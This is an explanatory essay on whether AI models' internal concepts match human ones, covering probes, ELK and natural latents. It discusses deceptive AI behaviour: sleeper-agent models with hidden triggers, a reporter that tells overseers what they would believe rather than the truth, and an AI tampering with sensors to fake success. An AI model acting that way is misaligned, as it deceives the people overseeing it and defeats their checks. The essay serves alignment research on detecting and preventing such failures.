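# When a Model's Concepts Do Not Match the Human Concepts We Probe For

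## What would it mean for a model's concept to match a human one?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers that nobody sets by hand. Engineers choose a training procedure that adjusts these numbers until the network's outputs fit the data, but they do not choose which distinctions the network draws to produce those outputs. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to identify those distinctions, and much of it looks for ones people already have words for, such as those between true and false statements, honest and deceptive answers, or harmless and dangerous requests.

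A concept is a way of grouping cases together that a person or a model uses to predict, judge or act. An ontology is the whole set of concepts, and relations between them, that a person or a model uses to represent the world. An ontology mismatch occurs when a concept in one ontology has no single equivalent in another. Translators often face such mismatches. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) give the example of the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, which covers warmth, cosiness and sometimes friendship in a social setting. English has separate words for these but no single word that covers them all.

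The gap could be wider between people and AI models, since a model need not group cases the way people do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) allow for this in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, by defining a concept as a reusable unit of information that may or may not have a natural human description. They add that most interpretability research has focused only on concepts that have one.

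### Activations, directions and probes

As a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. In a language model, the activations at one layer for one word might be several thousand numbers. Researchers treat this list as a vector, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is defined by a set of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives the point's position along that direction.

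Interest in directions owes much to a 2013 finding about word vectors. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if the same step led from male words to female ones. How well such regularities hold depends on which analogies are tested. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known set of word vectors that solved 75% of the analogies in one collection but under 30% in a larger one.

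A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns a direction from human labels. Suppose the label is "dangerous request". A researcher collects requests, has people mark the dangerous ones, runs every request through the model (whose own numbers stay fixed) and records the activation vector *h* each time. A training algorithm then adjusts a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* until the score

*w · h + b*

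comes out high for the marked requests and low for the others. Finally the researcher scores a batch of requests that the training never touched.

Probes are commonly evaluated by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every positive case ranks below every negative one. In a 2024 study that Barez and colleagues describe, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues examined "sleeper agents", models with a hidden bad behavior that a trigger in the prompt sets off. They took the average activations for a "yes" to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", subtracted the average for a "no", and used the resulting direction as a detector. Its AUROC was above 0.99. They explained that triggered and ordinary prompts lay so far apart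 in activation space that many directions would have separated them. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents danger.

A human label, a feature and a name are different things. A label is what people assign to a case. A feature is a property that the model represents and computes with, whether or not people have a word for it. A name is what a researcher later calls the feature. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit whose activation tracked the positive and negative labels in a standard sentiment dataset reasonably well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The labels came from human readers, the feature is whatever property drives the unit's activation, and the name reflects a guess that the feature matches the labels. Hewitt and colleagues prefer to write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that the machine's way of grouping cases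 probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has yet identified.

### Human concepts and machine concepts

The standard picture of the problem is two overlapping circles, which Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used in a 2022 conference keynote. One circle, H, holds the concepts humans have, and the other, M, holds those a machine has. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), her example of something only in M was "move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol that baffled expert commentators and changed the course of the game. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) criticize interpretability research for mostly trying to fit the machine's concepts into the overlap.

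Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts that look shared would differ on careful inspection, but they assume this without measuring it. The diagram of circles can't show whether they are right either, because it places each concept either inside or outside a circle, and most mismatches are partial.

A model may lack a human concept entirely. This is the simplest mismatch to describe but one of the hardest to establish. In 2017 David Bau and colleagues compared the image regions that people had labeled with a concept to the regions that most strongly activated particular units of an image classifier. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, points out that only about a quarter of the human concepts matched any unit, even though an overlap of 4% counted as a match. But a concept with no unit of its own may still exist as a pattern across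 many units, so this result doesn't show which concepts the network lacked.

Conversely, a model can have a concept that people lack. Move 37 is a dramatic example, but there are more ordinary ones. Image classifiers pick up fine textures typical of sweaters, which reliably predict sweaters but which people don't use to recognize them.

One human concept can also correspond to many pieces of the model. In the network where Bau and colleagues found the most matches, up to 37 units matched "airplane". The overlap scores don't show whether those units were fragments of one concept or represented different things that airplanes have in common.

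The reverse is merging, where one model concept covers several human ones. Researchers at Anthropic examined one of the company's Claude models with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rebuilds activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one entry that was active for trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. The researchers called it "transit infrastructure", a reasonable label for all of these except wormholes. A single unit can also respond to things that have less in common, such as cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. This may be due to superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. If so, the model's concepts may be distinct even though the same unit responds to all of them.

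The remaining kind of mismatch, in which two concepts agree on familiar cases but differ on others, is the most misleading for anyone training a probe. Freiesleben observes that if basketballs are the only orange things in a set of labelled images, the direction a researcher calls "basketball" may really be "orange". Orange is then a confound, a property that occurs with the label in the training data, so a probe may track it instead.

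In a real case from 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues probed a network trained on game records of Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Linear probes for "black" against "white" reached only 62–75% accuracy, as Lee and colleagues report, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%. The network represented the board relative to the player about to move. Suppose a researcher had sampled only positions with Black to move. "Black" and "mine" would have been the same label, so the probe would have scored well on those positions but mislabeled nearly every disc when it was White's turn.

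### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to detect threats in messages, so people label each message "threat" or "no threat". The model has a feature for violent words but none for threats, and a probe trained on the labels finds the feature for violent words. The researchers check the probe on 100 ordinary messages. Later, someone assembles 100 difficult messages, consisting of 50 veiled threats ("It would be a shame if your daughter missed her bus") and 50 violent jokes.

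| Messages | Human label | Feature on | Feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Threat | 18 | 2 |
| Ordinary | No threat | 3 | 77 |
| Awkward | Threat | 5 | 45 |
| Awkward | No threat | 45 | 5 |

On the ordinary messages, label and feature agree in 18 + 77 = 95 cases out of 100. On the awkward ones, they agree in 5 + 5 = 10. If the probe's score is whether the feature is on, its AUROC is about 0.93 on the first set and 0.10 on the second, far below chance, because the jokes now usually score higher than the threats. Average performance barely changes if awkward messages are rare. If one message in a hundred is awkward, overall agreement drops from 95% to 94.15%.

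### Four tests of a match

Agreement on the test data is the check that almost every published probe passes. But the test cases usually come from the same collection as the training cases and share its accidental patterns, so any two concepts that coincide throughout the collection get the same score. In the example, a somewhat noisy detector of real threats would also have scored 95.

Checking agreement on unfamiliar data can distinguish the candidate concepts if some of the new cases fit one concept but not another. Ten thousand more ordinary messages would not have helped. Someone had to suspect that the probe was tracking violent words before they had a reason to collect jokes, and this kind of suspicion is harder to form when people have no word for the rival concept.

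A third test is whether the model uses the concept in its own computation. Activations can contain information that no later layer draws on, leftovers from earlier processing. To check, researchers intervene. In amnesic probing they delete the part of the activation vector that lies along the probe's direction,

*h′ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w*,

let the model carry on from *h′*, and see whether its behaviour changes. In activation patching they copy that part over from an input that has the property into the processing of one that lacks it, and see whether the output shifts accordingly. Barez and colleagues caution that a deletion without effect does not prove disuse, since the model may hold the same information somewhere else as well.

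Probes that agree with human labels can still do poorly at identifying what drives a model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They broke the probe's direction down into SAE latents, the entries of an SAE's dictionary. They ranked the latents by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. The top hundred latents in each ranking had 12 in common. Deleting shared latents flipped 13–27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6% for equally large sets that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random sets. The probe's direction therefore contained part of what drove the answers, along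 with much that did not. This is one probe on one model, and the SAE reconstructs the activations imperfectly, but other work has found a similar gap. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 14B a linear method could often recover which broader category a word belongs to, but the directions it found had only weak control over the model's predictions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in vision models that count objects, where middle-layer activations influenced the count although a probe could barely read it from them.

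A feature also does not match a human concept just because the model uses it. Deleting the invented model's violent-words feature might change half of its replies. That would show that the model relies on the feature, but the feature would still not be the concept of a threat.

The fourth test concerns relations to other concepts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied conceptual role semantics to language models. Under this philosophical theory, a concept is defined by the inferences it takes part in. People who recognize a message as a threat infer that somebody is the target and that harm may follow, and they may look for a demand or call the police. Violent words have different connections, such as to boxing reports and horror films. Freiesleben cites a case in which buying a bird could make an applicant eligible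 for a loan. People with more pets may well repay more often, so a model that relies on pet ownership could agree with the records, but anyone who understands creditworthiness knows that buying a pet does not improve it.

Researchers often compare relations geometrically, by checking whether two systems place the same cases close together and the same cases far apart. Similar geometry at best suggests that the concepts match. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that models can have similar geometries while responding to different properties of the input.

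### Concepts or proxies

Some philosophers doubt that networks have any human concepts. Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept applies, and removing or altering it must remove or alter the concept's role in the model's predictions. Based on the evidence up to 2023, he thought networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. He guessed that most of the concepts useful for pure prediction are ones people do not use.

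Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, is more sceptical. In his view, networks develop functional concept proxies, which play the same causal roles as a concept across some set of tasks but fail to do so on some task outside that set. A proxy can be recognised by a missing or absurd link to other concepts, which tends to surface when someone alters the task slightly. Boge also argues that human concepts are plastic. A student's idea of epigenetics starts out nearly empty and grows as it connects to other things the student learns, and he doubts that training on one fixed objective can produce anything similar. His title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people around it. The "actually smart" version is a network that succeeds because its proxies pick up real patterns for which no human has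 a concept.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* takes a more favorable view of the models, finding several respects in which Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is comparable to a human concept. It also discusses an awkward episode in which Claude described its own physical form as the bridge after researchers artificially strengthened the feature. Many philosophers hold that a real concept can be used correctly or incorrectly. Some of them think this requires only that others can judge the use as right or wrong, a condition language models plausibly meet.

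Part of this dispute is about what "concept" means. If a concept is any grouping that a model uses to predict, judge or act, then Boge's proxies are concepts, including "violent words". His definition still exactly describes the threat detector's problem, which is that *T* includes ordinary messages and excludes veiled threats.

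## Why would alignment depend on finding human concepts inside a model?

If a company's threat detector responds to violent words instead of actual threats, the company can retrain or discard it. This kind of mismatch is harder to deal with when an AI system's goal depends on the concept. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and people express those intentions in human concepts, as in "keep the patients safe" or "don't deceive the auditors." If the system represents the world in other terms, alignment requires determining what "patient" and "deceive" correspond to in those terms. Alignment researchers call this the ontology identification problem.

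### A machine that makes diamonds

The usual example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment. Programmers want an AI with unlimited computing power to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems like an easy goal to specify because it has a crisp definition, carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, whereas people disagree about what happiness is. The programmers can still fail if they are wrong about what diamond ultimately consists of, or if they are right but don't know which parts of the AI's model of the world represent diamond.

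Suppose they know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build the AI so that it can only consider hypotheses in which the universe is made of indivisible atoms, with carbon as type 6. Its utility function, the rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, counts the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms. The AI's experiments then reveal protons and neutrons. A person in this position would readily decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" but gives no formula for it.

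This AI can't rebind anything, because it can't consider a universe without indivisible atoms. The simplest explanation it can consider is that an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the AI's webcam. So the AI tries to maximize diamond in the imagined universe that contains the computer, and nobody can predict what it would do in the real universe as a result.

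Allowing richer hypotheses causes the other failure. If the AI can use any program that predicts its webcam well, the programmers have no general way to find what represents diamonds inside it. They can interpret only the predicted images, and an AI whose goal is images of diamonds can get them by taking over the webcam. A realistic AI would probably have this problem well before it discovered new physics. It would use the concept of wings when designing aircraft and of atoms when doing chemistry, and it could switch at any time to a more efficient way of representing diamonds.

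Even a successful rebinding involves choices. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. The original definition of carbon didn't mention neutrons, so it doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts. Arbital compares this to chimpanzees. People who value persons, and then learn that minds have parts, must decide how much to care about a creature that has only some of those parts. Learning more neuroscience doesn't settle the question. The AI could ask its programmers if it can still identify them, but its concept of "programmer" can also stop matching anything when its model of physics changes.

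### Translating a goal into a new ontology

For very small worlds, de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, worked out a way to do the rebinding mathematically. An agent faces an ontological crisis, in his terms, when it replaces its ontology and its old goal is no longer well defined in the new one. His remedy is a map φ that takes each state *s* of the new ontology to the old states *t* it most resembles, with a probability for each. The agent then values a new state by the old utility of whatever it maps to:

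*U*₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) *U*₀(*t*), summed over the old states *t*.

Finding φ requires a second map, ψ, from old states back to new ones. With a good pair of maps, each model can be used to approximate the other's predictions. For example, φ translates a new state into the old ontology, the old model predicts what an action will do, and ψ translates the result back. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly, or ψ*T*₀φ ≈ *T*₁, where *T*₀ and *T*₁ are the two models' tables of transition probabilities for that action. The two models should also predict the same sense data. A computer search adjusts φ and ψ to make the total discrepancy as small as it can.

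De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to be at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten searches, φ matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new corridor's middle square about evenly between the two old interior squares. The translated utility was 1 for the right end and 0 everywhere else, as common sense would suggest.

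This goal was easy, though, because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. If it had instead wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same map would assign full value to the fourth of the five squares and roughly half to the middle one, and nothing in either model shows whether that is right. The interior squares look alike and differ only in their distance from the ends. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it requires too much computation to use on large models.

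### Caring about things nobody observes

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that human values are mostly about latent variables, the quantities in a person's model of the world that the person infers and doesn't observe directly. For example, our eyes register light, and from it we infer trees, cars and other people's happiness.

Wentworth treats a person as an idealized agent that chooses the action with the highest expected utility, E[*u*(*X*)], where *X* stands for the variables in that person's own world-model. People want the actual values of these variables to be good. For example, they want a friend to be happy, not just to seem happy. But a variable has an actual value only if it corresponds to something in the world. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do to help.

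In one of his examples, an AI shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is going on in a country that hardly makes the news, and the person doesn't notice it. When the pictures show mass graves, the person ranks that world low, so the AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news. The AI could ask people to rank its actions instead, but they can't foresee all the consequences, and some actions may not fit their world-model at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fit a premodern person's. Observing people's behavior would also miss some of what they value, because someone can care about strangers whose lives they will never affect, and none of their choices will show it.

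The result is a dilemma. An AI that plans with the human's world-model inherits its mistakes, while one that plans with a better model may have nothing in it that corresponds to what the human values. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another model, a person's latent variables correspond to, if any. Wentworth thinks some cases have an answer. "Tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and since examining one tree tells you about others, a very different mind would have reason to notice it too. (His later theory of natural latents tries to make this precise.)

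His idealized agent has a fixed utility function, but people may not have one. Someone who learns that there are no ghosts might stop caring about them, or start caring about the memory of the dead. So people may have to decide part of the correspondence themselves, as with the chimpanzees.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned the worry into a concrete training problem, usually called ELK. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI contains a predictor that uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to that model.

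Some of those actions may swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The people watching can't tell, but the predictor's internal state must somehow reflect the trick, or the predictor could not have predicted the footage. The plan is to train a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Its training examples come from cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

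At least two reporters would pass this training. Let *z* be the predictor's internal state, *a* the actions and *v* the video. *T* translates *z* into the variables a human uses, *H* is the inference a human would draw from *a* and *v*, and *q* gives the answer to the question.

- Direct translator: answer = *q*(*T*(*z*))
- Human simulator: answer = *q*(*H*(*a*, *v*))

The direct translator answers according to what the predictor has inferred, while the human simulator answers according to what a person would believe after watching. People can only label cases where they know what happened, and in those cases both give the same answers.

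| What happens | Video | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No reliable label | No | Yes |

Training uses only the first two rows, so both reporters have the same training error. If people mislabel some examples, the human simulator has the lower training error because it reproduces their mistakes.

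More knowledgeable labelers provide only limited help. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then supply the true label. A reporter could match those labels by simulating a more careful human who checks for every trick a human could think of. They also consider using AI assistants to teach people new science. The reporter could then simulate the best-informed human available, but it would still fail on tricks that exploit facts those humans never learned.

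### When the predictor has no diamond

The difficulty of direct translation depends on the predictor's ontology. In the easy version, the predictor tracks what is at every position in space, while the human thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator only has to find the position that contains a diamond and look up which of those places includes that position.

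Now suppose the predictor represents only atoms or quantum fields. The direct translator then has to define a diamond, a pedestal and a vault in those terms. This undermines the most natural fix, which is to favor simpler reporters during training. The translator may start out simpler, because it needs only definitions of the relevant human concepts, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But the translator gets longer as the predictor gets larger and less like a person's way of thinking, and the simulator stays the same size, so at some point the simulator is the simpler of the two.

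Penalizing slow reporters has a similar weakness, though Christiano and colleagues found it more promising because a translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. They also tried penalizing reporters that depend on the late stages of the predictor's computation, where the video appears. Their counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera to always show a diamond and only then decides whether to steal it. A reporter can then use the early stages of the computation to work out that people will believe the diamond is there, and answer "yes" before the theft.

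Another idea was for people to adopt the predictor's own model and use it to label examples. If that model does not represent diamonds or robbers, people could use it to predict footage but would have no obvious way to label anything else.

Christiano and colleagues didn't think an AI that reasons purely in atoms was likely. They worried more about messy mismatches, where nobody would recognize the AI's concepts and ours as higher-level and lower-level descriptions of the same thing. They were also very unsure how much of the remaining difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) came from ontology identification, and put it at anywhere from 5% to 50%.

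The ELK problem stops making sense if the predictor's concepts are too different from ours. Christiano and colleagues count a reporter as a failure only if its answer is unambiguously wrong, the model understands the question, and the model knows the answer is wrong. These conditions assume some overlap between the model's ontology and ours. If the predictor's state were the same for a real diamond and a fake, there would be no knowledge to elicit and no fact about what a direct translator should say. So ELK can allow for a predictor with no *single* part that represents the diamond, but some function of its state has to track the diamond.

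It is less clear how much overlap this guarantees. Two systems can track the same ship, one by radar and the other from port schedules and crew gossip. They agree on where it is but share almost nothing else, so someone who understood the first could study the second for a long time without finding where it represents the ship. A method for finding the diamond might need the human and the predictor to track it in roughly the same way, which is a much stronger assumption than that both track it. The translation needn't cover everything, though. If the reporter correctly indicates that the diamond is gone, the guards can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

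### A proof about training on behavior

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to have either real progress or a clear sense of the difficulty within a year. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behavior is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

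The paper models the world as a causal diagram of variables, only some of which the developers can observe. An honest agent, when asked about a variable, gives the value it considers most probable. A robustly capable agent acts optimally under every change in circumstances within some range. An evaluator grades each answer against its own best guess. An agent that answers with that guess is an "evaluation simulator", a generalization of the human simulator.

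In one of their examples, an engineer grades an AI that judges whether code is correct. During training, the code is simple enough that the engineer is always right. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" therefore earn the same reward, and the same policies are optimal for both. The right answers differ only when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to spot. According to the theorem, if the evaluator errs under some conditions outside training, a strategy that does not favor one robustly capable agent over another may produce the evaluation simulator, which in this example is the AI that says what the engineer would say.

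The reasoning is close to the original argument about the vault, and the theorem is mostly useful for showing exactly what that argument requires. A second theorem has a more pessimistic result. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, then *every* robustly capable agent is the evaluation simulator, because copying the mistakes is rewarded. This theorem has more technical conditions, including that the agent's answer doesn't change the world it is asked about.

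Friedl and colleagues explicitly set ontology mismatch aside by assuming that the agent and the developers share the same set of variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. So their impossibility result holds even if every human concept has a perfect counterpart in the model. A mismatch adds a further difficulty, because it's unclear what would count as an honest answer about something with no counterpart in the agent's model.

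The theorem shows that training *may* produce a simulator but gives no probability, so it is consistent with a method that produces honest agents 999 times in 1,000. It also assumes that training is "indifferent", whereas real training methods find some solutions much more easily than others. If honest reporters were the easy ones to find, which nobody has shown, feedback on behavior might usually be enough.

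The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use the model's internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability as future work. But a truth probe trained on human labels has the same ambiguity as the reporter, because "true" and "what a labeler would believe" both fit the labeled examples. To resolve this ambiguity, the internal evidence has to add information that the labels lack, such as where in the computation an answer comes from.

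### Don't language models already understand us?

These concerns can seem dated now that language models give sensible answers to questions about carbon-14 or the moral status of chimpanzees. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* summarizes the dispute over what this shows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), once described a genie that is asked to get your mother out of a building and does so by throwing her out of it. Critics said that language models had turned out to have the common sense this genie lacked, and that MIRI should update its views. MIRI's researchers answered that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care about human values, not to understand them. Barnett says he isn't accusing them of having predicted that AIs wouldn't understand. His argument is about how hard human values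 are to specify, which is a separate question from whether an AI will understand them or act on them.

In the vault problem, the model is assumed to understand the questions it is asked. Christiano and colleagues say that a model understands a question if it can predict how people would answer nearly any hypothetical about it. The human simulator is extremely good at this, which is why it is dangerous. Either reporter would probably talk fluently and sensibly about diamonds, so we can't use such talk to tell them apart. Alignment depends on whether the concept governs what the system does, including when nobody can check.

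An AI that predicts people well enough might do what they want without sharing their concepts. Even an AI that modeled the whole world as quantum fields, if it could predict perfectly what any person will say, could work out how to run a company in a way its owners would accept. This works as long as the owners are there to review its decisions, because their actual reactions are part of what it predicts. Once nobody is reviewing, "would accept" has to refer to something inside the AI's model, and training only checked that this matched the owners' reactions in cases where they did react. The match may well carry over to other cases, since training would have constantly exercised the AI's skill at using its model to predict people's opinions, but whether it does is the original question.

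In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that most of his differences with Yudkowsky come down to whether AIs will share human concepts. Yudkowsky had written that the contents of GPT-3 were "very likely, incredibly alien". Wentworth expects AIs to share most human concepts because the world itself favors them. If he is wrong, he writes, instructions can't reliably mean to the AI what they mean to us, interpretability yields only loose correlations, and an AI that wants to keep "humans" around may replace us with something that takes fewer resources and fits its own version of the word. He gave Yudkowsky's view of AI concepts a 10–20% chance of being basically right.

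Yudkowsky's reply was more qualified than the line Wentworth had quoted, because he expected some kinds of concepts to diverge from ours more than others. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expected more divergence in concepts about what one can do with things, and the most in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that has them. One of his examples is "easy to understand". An AI that has nothing like effort might sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them, and have no category for easy ones. He considers both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective. If he is right, a model could share our physics concepts and still lack the ones that alignment most needs.

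A commenter answered that predicting people requires modeling what goes on inside them, so an AI that predicts people well should represent their values fairly explicitly, including values they profess but don't live by, since those shape behavior too. The commenter saw little reason to expect the AI's *own* values to resemble the ones it represents. That seems right, and it makes Yudkowsky's point about reflective concepts more worrying for getting a model to act on human values than for finding those values in it. Another commenter asked whether two people with different brains face a smaller version of the same problem and, if so, how much difference is too much, but nobody in the exchange gave a figure.

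Yudkowsky also doubts whether current training methods can point an AI at any intended goal, even if a short translation of that goal exists. He guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about this. Wentworth didn't think so, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to point an AI at an intended goal either. He places some of his hope in finding a model's internal search process and redirecting it toward a chosen target. That plan requires the model to contain the target concept in a form people can find.

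A model's understanding of human concepts may still affect its motivations more than the story of the uncaring genie suggests. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that current models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean very early in development, which makes these concepts more likely to shape the models' motivations. By contrast, natural selection could not make early humans directly motivated by "inclusive genetic fitness", because none of them had the concept. This is a reason for some optimism about training, but only if the model's concept of "honesty" is close enough to ours in cases that people can't check.

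## Is there reason to expect different minds to form the same concepts?

Wentworth's guess that AIs will share most human concepts rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is the idea that some ways of summarizing the world are so much more useful than others that very different minds will settle on them. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is all you need to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Any mind that deals with gearboxes therefore has a reason to track the angle and ignore the atoms.

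In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a project plan from 2021, Wentworth split the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away from it.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

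Some of these claims can be true while others are false. There might be excellent short summaries of the world that people don't use. People and AIs might also share concepts for a reason unrelated to physics, such as the AIs having learned from people's writing.

The main argument for abstractability is based on chaos. When balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, tiny uncertainties about their positions grow until no one can predict where any ball will be. Only the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box remain useful for prediction. It isn't clear how far this generalizes. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of Wentworth's research program, criticized its progress and methods, and Wentworth largely accepted the complaint that several key claims lacked theoretical support. He had assumed, from intuitions about physics, that little information survives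 at a distance, and he conceded that this is arguably not true in general.

### When one agent's concept is a function of another's

The most developed result on convergence is a pair of theorems from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. They observe two parts of it, *X*₁ and *X*₂, which might be the detailed states of two well-separated regions of a gas. Each model also infers a latent variable, Λ. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about what they observe:

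P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Alice's model) = P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Bob's model)

Each agent's latent variable must also account for everything that connects the two parts. This condition is called mediation. It means that once you know Λ, learning *X*₁ tells you nothing further about *X*₂:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ)

Bob's latent variable can otherwise be anything. Alice wants a guarantee that hers is a function of his, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could in principle work out hers.

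She gets this guarantee if her variable also satisfies redundancy, which means that either part of the environment is enough to determine it:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both redundancy and mediation. The color of a bicycle is roughly redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, since any one patch shows the color. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to satisfying both conditions. It is nearly redundant because any sizeable chunk of the gas yields almost the same estimate of it. It nearly satisfies mediation because, once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about the motions of molecules in one chunk from those in a distant chunk.

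According to the first theorem, a mediator determines every redundant latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell explain that any information *X*₁ and *X*₂ share must go through the mediator, and a redundant variable is shared information. The theorem also has a very short proof when its conditions hold exactly. With the mediator fixed, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. But these two quantities are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Fixing the mediator therefore fixes the redundant variable.

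Bob's variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's natural latent, because hers is redundant and his is a mediator. For example, if Bob ignores temperature and tracks every molecule in the left half of the container, his description still determines the temperature. If his variable is also a natural latent, the two variables determine each other, so they contain the same information.

The second theorem is that *only* natural latents give Alice this guarantee. Bob could choose *X*₁ itself, which satisfies mediation because someone who already knows *X*₁ has nothing left to learn about it. He could also choose *X*₂. To be computable from whatever Bob chooses, Alice's variable must be computable from *X*₁ alone and from *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

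The theorems are about translation and don't show that Bob will use Alice's concept. Wentworth and Lorell give a less formal argument that he will. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so a mind with limited room for information has a reason to store it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a mind that can't rely on any single observation has a reason to use it.

### Two batches of coin flips

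Exact natural latents are rare, so the theorems also have approximate versions. These measure error in bits of entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about one variable when you know another. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty before you see the result.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator between the batches, because the flips are independent once you know the bias. The median is approximately redundant, because both batches usually have the same median.

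The exceptions occur when the coin is nearly fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the second median is seriously in doubt for about 6% of the possible biases. The uncertainty in those cases is about one bit, so the average over all biases is roughly 0.06 bits, or 0.058 by exact calculation. The error bound in the theorem is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits, so someone who knows the coin's bias is almost certain of the median.

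You can't recover the bias from the median, since coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.9 will both almost certainly give a median of heads. The median also fails to mediate. Even if you know that most flips in both batches were heads, seeing 900 heads in the first makes you expect more heads in the second. So the median can be translated into Bob's terms if he tracks the bias, but it isn't a natural latent. The bias is nearly a natural latent, because either batch gives nearly the same estimate of it.

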